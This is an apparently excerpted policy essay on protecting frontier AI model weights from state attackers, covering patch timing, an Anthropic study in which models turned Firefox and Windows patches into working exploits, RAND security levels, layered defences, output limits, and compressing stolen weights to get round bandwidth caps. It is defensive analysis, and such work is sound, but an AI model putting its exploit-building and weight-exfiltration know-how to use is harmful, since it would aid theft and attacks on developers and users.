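Fast patching therefore becomes more valuable as AI shortens the time that vulnerabilities stay secret. The percentages are slightly lower when the vendor needs time to write a patch. If that took two weeks, the reduction for a vulnerability that stayed secret for 90 days would be 22 percent.

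Counting only days of exposure understates the benefit of fast patching, because far more attackers can use a flaw once it is public. Suppose one state knows about a flaw for 6.9 years before a patch comes out, and 100 groups can exploit it from then until the patch is installed. Cutting installation time from 30 days to 1 removes about 53 percent of the total exposure, measured as days multiplied by the number of attackers, but it doesn't shorten the state's 6.9 years.

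Many organisations are getting slower at installing updates. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The median time to resolve a flaw on that list has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to the technology policy group Aspen Digital (2026).

### When a rumour is enough

Vendors try to keep a flaw confidential until the patch is ready, but this is hard in open-source projects, where people often discuss a fix in public before releasing it. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, described a website that started receiving probes for a flaw about ten minutes after developers shared a patch for discussion (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). He had thought it reasonable to release a fix within a week or two.

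The probes tried to reach files outside the website's own folder. Automated scanners try this on websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes another observation from Madhavapeddy that is harder to dismiss. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents found the exploit knowing only roughly what the flaw was about, and they could have done so before the public patch. This is one expert's experience with one project, but it fits what others have found about AI and known flaws.

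If a rumour about a flaw is enough to help someone find it, keeping the details confidential protects users much less until the flaw is fixed. A vendor that warns its largest customers early may reveal the flaw to anyone who hears about the warning. The same risk applies to the protective advice that the US Equities Review Board can send to companies about flaws it keeps secret.

### Anthropic's test of patches as a guide to exploits

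Attackers can compare the versions of a program before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then work out how to exploit the old version. This method, called patch diffing, used to take experts weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited.

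Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much faster AI models could do this. They started with 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Each model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. It had a text editor and a command line but no internet access. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for each flaw because it would have shown the model how to trigger the flaw.

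The models first had to show that they had found the patched flaw by writing a file that crashed the old version but not the new one. Each had three attempts per patch. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with 2 of the 18 patches and Opus 4.8 with 11. Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, succeeded with 14. It produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. In a separate test with 50 attempts per patch, it succeeded every time on seven of the flaws.

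The models then had to turn crashes into exploits. To succeed, an exploit had to read a secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, and fail against the patched version. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and two older models built one each.

The second part of the study used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, each of which let an ordinary account gain full control of the machine. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled programs and an automatic reconstruction of their code. They also had Microsoft's short public description of each flaw and a Windows Server machine for testing.

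Mythos Preview used 18 of the 21 flaws to crash the machine, in under six hours and for about $2,200. It turned eight of the flaws into exploits that gained full control, for $15,700 in all, or about $2,000 each. No other model completed such an exploit, although Opus 4.8 came close.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one rated unlikely. A developer that delays updates based on these ratings is therefore taking a bigger risk than the ratings indicate.

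### Exploits compared with update schedules

Firefox updates itself, and Mozilla releases patches faster than most vendors. But for these flaws, a median of 19 days passed between a fix appearing in Firefox's public code and the release containing it. Mythos Preview would have produced its first exploit about 18 days before users could install the patched version.

For open-source software, the vendor's release schedule can matter more than how quickly users install updates. If an organisation takes a week to install a Firefox release, attackers can study a typical fix for 26 days before the organisation installs it. Installing the release within a day only reduces that to 20 days. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly point releases, which should help more than faster installation.

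With Windows, attackers usually first see a fix on the day customers can install it, so customers gain much more by patching quickly. Xiao and colleagues used Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as an example of fairly quick patching. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's machines, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. They estimated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the machines received the update.

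These exploits would not have been enough for a break-in. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker would still have needed a way out of the browser's sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run code on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also left out finding a target, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

The researchers also told the models that each change fixed a security flaw and how serious the flaw was. An attacker watching Firefox's public code would first have to pick such fixes out of many ordinary changes. The reported times are the fastest of three attempts, and the researchers had turned off the safeguards on their public models. But an attacker could make many more attempts, and Anthropic and its competitors have released newer models since June. The test is good evidence that writing an exploit no longer takes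 long enough to give defenders weeks to update, even if a whole attack takes longer than an hour.

Attacks in the rest of 2026 fit that conclusion. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). An analyst at Google told Greig that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions than to look for new zero-days.

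Some organisations have already decided that they cannot patch in time. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026) reports that some operators took their websites offline when flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, became public on 21 October. The flaws affected websites of the Dutch government and the European Patent Office. An AI developer could also take its public website offline, but switching off its VPN gateway would stop much of its staff from working.

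The number of updates makes it harder to patch quickly. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft's monthly release covered 975 flaws in September and 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 before June. The figures come from Talos, Cisco's threat research unit. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. A developer could prioritize those four, but it would then be relying on someone else to be attacked first and notice the attack.

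### Does fixing flaws use up the supply?

Patching could eventually become less urgent if each fix left attackers fewer flaws to find. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether fixes have that effect.

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that it might not, and that looking for flaws could then do more harm than good. Publishing a flaw causes some damage, because attackers exploit it on machines that nobody has updated. Keeping quiet causes damage only if an attacker finds the same flaw, but then the victims suffer secret attacks as well as the later public ones. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if:

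**p × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage**

If the two kinds of damage are equal, publishing a flaw is worthwhile only when the probability that an attacker would have found it anyway is above 50 percent. In a product with a nearly endless supply of flaws, the chance that two people find the same one is tiny, so publishing would rarely be worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on how much damage the attacks do. If secret attacks would cause nine times as much damage as public ones, p has to be only 10 percent. The theft of model weights could be such a case, because a spy who quietly uses a zero-day may do more harm than all the criminals who exploit it later. Fast patching also reduces the damage from public attacks, which strengthens the case for publishing.

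Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in a public database of flaws. He examined one version each of Windows, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, with between 39 and 111 flaws apiece, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery. He also grouped flaws from many products by the year they first appeared, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He acknowledged that the data were too noisy to prove that the rate was constant, but they gave no good reason to think that the products were running out of flaws.

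Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied that the database was unsuitable because it often gave the wrong date for a flaw's first appearance and left out many older flaws. Ozment also found that different people had fairly often found the same flaws in Microsoft's products, which is hard to explain if the supply of flaws is endless.

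A year later, Ozment and Schechter used a better dataset in *Milk or Wine*. They traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security, back to the code that caused them. They focused on the 87 already present when their 7.5-year study began. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found about 68 percent of the old flaws by the end, which would leave roughly 42.

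That supports depletion, but only slow depletion. Half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, in a product that should be close to the best case. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people were searching, so reports might have fallen because researchers lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing flaws in Mozilla's products rose and fell with the number of fixes, which makes it hard to tell whether a drop in fixes reflects fewer remaining flaws or less effort.

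In a later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues examined 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. They found that known flaws per line of code fell in both, but warn that the figures for recent versions may rise as people discover more flaws.

### Sparse and dense searching

AI has changed the amount of searching for flaws, an effect none of the older studies could measure. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* points out that fixing one flaw makes a visible difference in a product with six, but almost none in a product with 6,000. HackerOne argues that the security industry's tools found flaws slowly, so the industry behaved as if flaws were rare.

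In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin considers how much of the software attackers and defenders have each searched. An attacker can use the flaws it has found that defenders have not. While both sides search only a small part of the code, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can still use nearly all of those it finds. Chauvin expects AI to favour defence eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027.

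A calculation shows why the change could be difficult. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find.

| Share that each side finds | Flaws the attacker finds | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 48 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | 10 |

As both sides get better at finding flaws, the attacker at first has more usable ones. The number peaks when each side finds half of all flaws, and when each finds 90 percent, the attacker still has almost twice as many as at the start. In practice, both sides may use similar AI models and find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders, while slow patching would help attackers.

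The evidence suggests that defenders of most software are a long way from finding every security bug. In Firefox 148, Mozilla fixed 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found. Two versions later, it fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found. The better model may also have had more time and better tools, but the first search clearly had not found every bug. VentureBeat reported that Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a server with two packets of data. The search cost about $20,000. The flaw had gone undetected through all the reviews that Ozment and Schechter, and later Shi and colleagues, took as signs of progress.

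Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues optimistically that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. The Firefox team had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It expects this to continue because people design software like Firefox in separate parts they can understand. Talos expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code, but Microsoft's October total was still 45 percent above September's.

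Patching seems likely to use up the flaws in old, well-maintained code such as curl, where Mythos found only one. But reducing the number of flaws does not protect anyone from a state until nearly all of them have been found, and no one has shown that this has happened for the software an AI developer runs.

### Incomplete fixes and new flaws

A patch can create new flaws or fail to end the exposure. Rescorla's calculations leave out the first possibility, and the simplest version of the three-period model leaves out the second. Researchers who examined security fixes in open-source projects in 2017 found that about 7 percent of the fixes failed to remove the flaw completely and nearly 5 percent damaged the software in some other way.

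An incomplete fix may be worse than a late one, because it shows attackers which part of the code is weak while users who have installed it think they are safe. The flaw is unfixed again, and it is also secret again if only an attacker notices what the programmer missed. AI models that can work backwards from a patch to a flaw can also check whether the patch covers every way of reaching it. Vendors can use the same models to test their patches before releasing them. If 7 percent of Microsoft's 1,415 October fixes were incomplete, about 100 flaws would still be partly open, though Microsoft's true rate may be quite different.

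Faulty patches are also the reason careful organisations do not install every update at once. An AI developer could lose days of computing time if an update breaks its training system. Testing each update on a few machines first reduces that risk but leaves the rest unpatched for longer. Organisations usually compromise by updating exposed equipment such as VPN gateways immediately and testing updates for internal systems for longer, though this delay helps an attacker who is already inside.

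New code adds flaws of its own. Shi and colleagues found that the number of flaws per line in newly written code rose and fell without lasting improvement, so today's programmers do not reliably write safer code than earlier ones. On average, a version of Firefox had about 46 unfixed flaws per million lines, including those discovered only later, compared with about 4 for OpenBSD. At those rates, a developer that adds a million lines to its internal tools would add between 4 and 46 flaws, and probably more, because the counts leave out flaws that nobody has found yet.

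New security features can also add flaws. In Ozment and Schechter's study, one OpenBSD version introduced an encryption library and a program for exchanging keys. The new code in that version had 33 reported flaws per million lines, nearly four times the rate in the original code. The rate may be higher only because researchers examined such important code more closely, but attackers have the same reason to do so.

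Mozilla acknowledges that AI-written programs might become too complicated for humans to understand, in which case the difficulty of finding bugs could grow as fast as bug-finding tools improve. AI developers are especially exposed because their own models write so much of their software.

### Which attackers fast patching stops

RAND's scores give a rough measure of what perfect patching would achieve. For each class of attacker, the table shows the highest score among the four ways of running unauthorised code and attacks on flaws in machine-learning software. The second row leaves out flaws whose patches the target has not installed.

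| Highest score for a software flaw | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some updates missing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Every update installed at once | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Fast patching makes the largest difference to OC2, the lone professional, whose chance of success falls from 60–80 percent to 20–40 percent. Amateurs also lose their best way in through software, though both can still try to trick employees. An OC2 budget of $10,000 would now pay for five Windows exploits like those in Anthropic's test, at $2,000 each, so missing updates are probably more dangerous than RAND's 2024 scores suggest.

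Prompt patching does not change the highest score for the criminal groups in OC3, because the best of them have a few zero-days of their own. But it stops them from using known flaws where they lack a zero-day, as attackers did in the 2025 SonicWall exploit chain. They must then find or buy a zero-day for every barrier where they cannot use a stolen password.

The scores for OC4 and OC5 do not change. These are the attackers that SL4 and SL5 must stop, so no developer can reach either level through patching alone. Mozilla says the browser industry used to aim to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with "functionally unlimited budgets" could afford them, and a leading state comes close to having such a budget.

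Vendors can do more against a state than a developer can, by finding and fixing the flaws in the state's stockpile. If a state had 50 zero-days, each with a 5 percent chance of working against a given barrier, its chance of getting through would be 92 percent. If vendors fixed half of those flaws and the developer installed every patch within a day, the state's chance would still be 72 percent.

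## Defences that assume unpatched flaws

A developer can arrange its systems so that a zero-day for its firewall is not enough to reach the weights. For security levels SL3 and above, RAND assumes that attackers have some unexpected advantage, such as being insiders, holding zero-days, or having studied the system for longer than its builders.

### Giving attackers less to attack

A zero-day is useful only if the attacker can send input to the flawed program. The attack surface is every point that accepts such input, from open network ports to USB sockets. If the developer removes a program, attackers can no longer use its flaws. RAND makes reducing the attack surface the main theme of SL3 and quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding a bug in it is a detail.

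The most important change is to stop people and programs from reading the weight files directly, since an attacker who takes over their accounts could read the files too. At SL3, staff mostly work through an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output. Researchers who train the model further get a wider interface that still hides the weights. Even a narrow interface can leak the weights if it includes a function that returns a single weight by its position, because someone could run that function repeatedly until they had collected them all.

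Some research needs freer access to the weights than this. RAND suggests letting up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with strict limits on the output, and letting up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network. No more than 20 should be able to make copies.

SL4 requires a much smaller attack surface. Staff with access use stripped-down computers such as Chromebooks, and requests from outside pass through specialised chips that cannot run arbitrary code. The developer removes cameras, speakers and wireless parts from the machines that hold the weights. The remaining system should be small enough for specialists to check thoroughly, often by hand. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass such a check, because they depend on so much outside code. Securing or replacing these platforms would take a very large effort.

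### Two, four or eight layers

RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it should still protect the weights after all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND treats the whole system's security as having failed. RAND lets the developer's security team choose the layers, which might include encryption inside the chip, a physical limit on output, and a rule that several people must approve any change to the code that handles the weights. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before such changes take effect, so that an attacker who has taken over several employees' laptops cannot propose and approve a change overnight.

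The earlier calculation for one barrier extends easily to several. If the attacker holds n zero-days, each has a chance f of working against a given layer, and there are k layers with nothing in common, then:

**chance of passing every layer = (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ)ᵏ**

| Attacker's collection | One layer | Two layers (SL3) | Four layers (SL4) | Eight layers (SL5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 zero-days, each with a 5% chance of fitting | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
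| 50 zero-days, 5% chance | 92% | 85% | 73% | 53% |
| 50 zero-days, 1% chance | 39% | 16% | 2.4% | 0.06% |
| 100 zero-days, 1% chance | 63% | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |

Two layers are plenty against an attacker with two zero-days. If an attacker has 50, each with a 5 percent chance of working against a given layer, the attacker has a 73 percent chance of passing four layers and a 53 percent chance of passing eight. Reducing the attack surface helps much more than doubling the layers. If it cuts the chance of each zero-day working from 5 to 1 percent, the attacker's chance of passing four layers falls to 2.4 percent. Extra layers help most when a developer has already removed most of the software an attacker could reach.

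The percentages are illustrative, and the formula leaves out time. A state stuck at the fifth layer can look for a flaw in it, so a layer may only delay the attack, but the delay gives defenders more chances to notice it. If defenders have a 20 percent chance of catching the attacker at each layer, an attacker with 50 zero-days, each with a 5 percent chance of working against a given layer, gets through four layers unnoticed 30 percent of the time and through eight only 9 percent of the time. With eight layers, detection reduces the attacker's chance of success more than the barriers do.

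Defenders can try to improve detection by leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts think they don't work.

### A flaw that all the layers share

Layers of defence in real companies often share components. The firewall, the weight server and the monitoring tools may all run on the same operating system kernel, or on virtual machines controlled by the same hypervisor. One identity system may decide who can log in to all of them. An attacker who takes over the identity system can log in to every layer as an administrator, without using another exploit.

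Suppose the attacker has a chance q of holding a zero-day for the shared part. The formula becomes:

**overall chance = q + (1 − q) × chance of passing every layer separately**

The attacker's chance of getting through every layer can never be lower than q, the chance of exploiting a part that all the layers share. If q is 10 percent, an attacker with 50 zero-days, each with a 1 percent chance of working against a given layer, gets through four layers 12 percent of the time and eight layers 10 percent of the time. Adding a hundred more layers would still leave the chance at 10 percent. If the shared part is as easy to exploit as any single layer, eight layers protect about as well as one.

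A developer with several layers should therefore look for what they have in common before adding another, and can then use different products for different layers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires all traffic between a developer's sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of holding a zero-day for each device, the chance that both fail is 10 percent if the devices are identical and 1 percent if they are unrelated.

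The devices may be less independent than they look. The standard defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, but two manufacturers could build on the same encryption library, and a flaw there would affect both devices. Variety also gives staff more products to configure and update, and so more chances to make a mistake.

Layers of defence can also share a weakness in the people who run them. An administrator with rights over every layer could disable them all, much as Peter Williams could both steal Trenchant's exploits and oversee the investigation into the leak.

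### Removing flaws in advance

Many exploits depend on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. The programming languages C and C++ largely rely on the programmer to avoid these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust catch most of them, either before the program runs or by stopping it when the error occurs. Rewriting a program in such a language removes many flaws that its developers don't know about, possibly including some that a state has stockpiled.

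In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, build on TRACTOR, its programme for translating C into Rust, and make formal verification practical for AI developers. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, so it makes sense to start with the small part that handles the weights.

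Neither method removes every flaw. The AI-built exploit that Google reported in May 2026 used a login rule that trusted the wrong people, and a programmer could make the same mistake in Rust. A proof covers only what the specification mentions. The program can still be insecure if the specification is wrong or the chip it runs on has a flaw.

The developer can also search for zero-days in the products it uses. RAND recommends that the security team at SL4 include a significant number of people who can find important flaws in widely used software, and that SL5 add a dedicated team, like Google's Project Zero, focused on whatever protects the weights. In 2024 this meant hiring some of the scarcest specialists in the industry. AI has since made such searches much cheaper, and a leading developer can use models that it hasn't released.

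The developer also knows which products it runs and how it has configured them, while an attacker has to find this out. When its team finds a flaw, the developer can report it to the vendor and turn off the affected feature without waiting for a patch.

Every layer is harder to breach when an attacker has fewer usable flaws. Suppose an attacker has 50 zero-days, each with a 5 percent chance of working against any given layer. If rewriting code and searching for flaws removed half of them, the attacker's chance of passing four layers would fall from 73 to 27 percent, and the chance of passing eight from 53 to 7 percent. Searching would probably remove a smaller share than this, because the flaws a state still holds will tend to be the hardest to find. A team that finds half of all the flaws in a product may remove much less than half of the state's collection.

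### Limits on what can leave

All the measures so far try to stop attackers from reaching the weights. An output limit works even if they succeed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have taken more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever flaw they used.

RAND proposes limits on outgoing data that vary by security level (SL). At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights might receive no more than 400 kilobytes of output an hour, or less than 1 percent of the size of the weights a year. At SL4, a limit of perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights a year covers every continuous connection out of the protected system. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network by any route.

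The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the amount of data that can leave each day. For example, 2 terabytes at 10 gigabytes a day takes 200 days. But thieves can shrink the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) showed that thieves can compress a model much more than developers normally do, because a stolen copy doesn't have to run until the thief has repaired it.

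Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight. They describe this as 16-fold compression, though it is closer to 14-fold if the original used 16 bits per weight. They then repaired the compressed model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the amount used to train the original. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6 percent. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the compressed file must have preserved most of what the original learned.

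The table shows how long it would take to copy a 1-terabyte model under each limit.

| Output limit | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 600 days | 38 days | 6 days |
| 5% of the original size a year | 7,300 days | 456 days | 73 days |
| 1% of the original size a year | 36,500 days | 2,281 days | 365 days |
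| 400 kilobytes an hour | 104,167 days | 6,510 days | 1,042 days |

The last column is the least certain. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might be compressed by a factor of up to 160 because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the repaired model. To allow for some compression, RAND had advised developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file.

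For a model of this size, the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month adds up to 60 percent of the weights in a year, which looks loose. But several people must review and approve whatever leaves the isolated network, and the stricter SL4 limit still applies to continuous connections. The two limits would be the same for a 12-terabyte model.

A slow theft also gives defenders time to notice it. If they have a 1 percent chance of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes 600 days has a 0.2 percent chance of staying hidden, compared with 68 percent for one that takes 38 days. Compression can therefore turn a nearly hopeless theft into one that will probably succeed.

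If the bandwidth limit is a setting in a router's software, an attacker with a zero-day for that router can remove it, cutting the time to copy the uncompressed model from 20 years to 2.2 hours. An attacker with enough zero-days may well have one that works against a software limit, so RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4, for instance a cable that can't carry more data. Five percent of a terabyte a year is about 13 kilobits per second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem.

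A slow cable has no software to exploit, but data can still leave through a second, forgotten cable or on an employee's portable drive. RAND suggests testing for such gaps by running a program inside the protected system that continually tries to copy itself to the internet. Output limits protect only large files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a valuable training technique can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

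RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some found them extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate use. Each view may be right for some systems, because a model used by a few hundred researchers sends out much less data than one with millions of customers.

### Keeping the weights encrypted while they run

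A server normally decrypts the weights in order to use them, so an attacker who controls its operating system can read them from memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by having the chip protect the data even from the operating system. It works in three steps:

1. The chip uses a key built into it to prove that it is genuine and is running approved code. This proof is called attestation.
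2. The weights arrive encrypted, and only a protected area of the chip has the key to decrypt them.
3. The chip runs the model inside that area and releases only the model's answers.

With confidential computing, an attacker with a kernel zero-day would find only encrypted data. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, although in mid-2024 the technology for AI chips was not ready for everyday use.

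This defence still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely partly on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor's protection could expose the weights. A compromised server might also run individually approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. Possible remedies are having the chip check the order or merging the operations into larger blocks that specialists have verified.

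Developers also use many kinds of chip. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing. An attacker will go after the copy of the weights on the least protected chip.

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys, which an attacker could use to pass off their own machine as a trusted one. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise, but a state may be able to get someone into a data centre.

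Confidential computing can still be useful against zero-days despite the attack, since a hacker working only over the internet can't install such a device. Because of the attack, though, the developer also has to guard the building, and should refuse to send weights to any machine that isn't on its own list, even if the machine's attestation looks valid. Confidential computing also relies on firmware, and a zero-day in that firmware could affect every chip of the same type.

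### Isolated networks and the SL5 Standard

An outsider can't use a zero-day in a VPN gateway to get into an isolated, or air-gapped, network. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a draft on AI data centres from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology says they sometimes need such isolation.

States have got into isolated networks before. Stuxnet reportedly reached Iran's nuclear facilities through suppliers that the attackers had hacked. But Stuxnet only had to damage equipment, whereas someone stealing model weights also has to get a very large file out. Isolation also slows patching, because staff must carry in and check every update, so known flaws will probably last longer inside.

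The *SL5 Standard*, published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, combines isolation with several of the other measures. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in 2025 that includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

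Under the standard, a developer trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on an isolated network. Within that network, the systems that handle the weights sit in more isolated areas called weight enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Researchers run other experiments outside the enclaves.

Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. To stay within the limit, the developer can send out only a model's answers, without its intermediate reasoning. The most capable model might also write a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

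Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how strict the output limits should be, and they are unsure whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from a leading state. Training one model across several sites may be impossible if staff have to carry the data between them. One speculative answer is for the sites to exchange updates once a day on physical media.

The SL5 standard focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features, but it may still come too late. It is mainly meant to protect a company whose AI is close to automating AI research, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that by default SL5 will probably not be ready when a company reaches that point. Anthropic thinks its models could fully automate or greatly speed up AI research as soon as early 2027, a year or more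 before the task force's target date.

### Can developers work and serve customers this way?

The strictest measures make research harder. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, and even SL3 allows that access only on an isolated network. The measures most likely to hurt productivity were also the most controversial among RAND's experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest security levels to reshape how a company operates, especially if it also wants to protect its research ideas.

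Much of this burden falls on the people who work directly with the weights, so its size depends on how many models need the strictest protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with internal-only models that pose more risk than the company's best public model, such as versions without safeguards. That seems sensible, though the company would have to evaluate its internal models carefully to know which ones qualify.

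Cost is another obstacle. Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars and wanted the government to help build them, beginning with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. A company that pays for this security on its own may fall behind its competitors, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

Models that serve customers are harder to protect than internal ones because they have to send out a lot of data. If the average customer receives ten pages of text a day, the figure Brown and colleagues use, or about 30 kilobytes, a limit of 5 percent of a terabyte a year would allow only about 4,600 customers. To serve a million, the developer would need about 220 separate systems, each with its own copy of the weights. If they all ran the same software, one exploit chain might work on all of them. An attacker who controlled them all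 could take a different piece of the weights from each and have the whole model in about a month, even without compression.

Compressing the text would help, since text usually shrinks more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would write the full answers and send the stronger model only short questions. This could work for some tasks, but customers would lose some of the stronger model's ability.

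For SL5, RAND prefers a sealed device that stores the weights, runs the model and has no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Until someone builds one, a developer can probably protect an internal model much better than one it sells.

### Is SL3 enough, or SL5 impossible?

Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The layer calculation gives some reason to doubt that SL3 is enough. An attacker with 50 zero-days gets through both of its layers 85 percent of the time if each zero-day has a 5 percent chance of working against a given layer, and 16 percent of the time if the chance is 1 percent. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so even 16 percent is too high for something as valuable as the weights.

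States mount only a handful of top-priority operations, and defences that fail against those can still stop the much more common OC4 operations. Such defences also force a state to use up more exploits and risk discovery for longer. A leading state may still get through eventually, as pessimists argue. RAND said in 2024 that SL5, the security level meant to withstand top-priority operations, was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

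Others think even these levels are too low. *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will involve, proposes defending early transformative AI against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. It also predicts that the weights of such a system will be among the most sought-after resources in history. A commenter objected that, if so, the developer would need more than SL5. The objection is strong, because a state would presumably make stealing such a model a top priority.

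### What AI developers claim

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It hopes and expects its current measures to achieve this, but says it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic doesn't claim in the roadmap that it could withstand a state's top-priority operation.

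An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2024, defined "most attackers" more specifically, including criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded about ten other groups able to build new attacks from zero-days, as well as states that specifically target the company. Anthropic's claim therefore did not cover the attackers with the largest stockpiles.

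*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with moving towards SL4 by allowing only approved programs to run and by limiting outgoing data. But Anthropic enforces that limit in the network rather than in hardware, so a flaw in the network equipment might let an attacker remove it.

A 2026 case shows the value of separating use of a model from access to its weights. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they could use the models but took no weights and did not enter the company's core networks. The access lasted several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The contractors were apparently not trying to steal weights, so the case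 is better evidence about detection than about how well the inner layers would hold.

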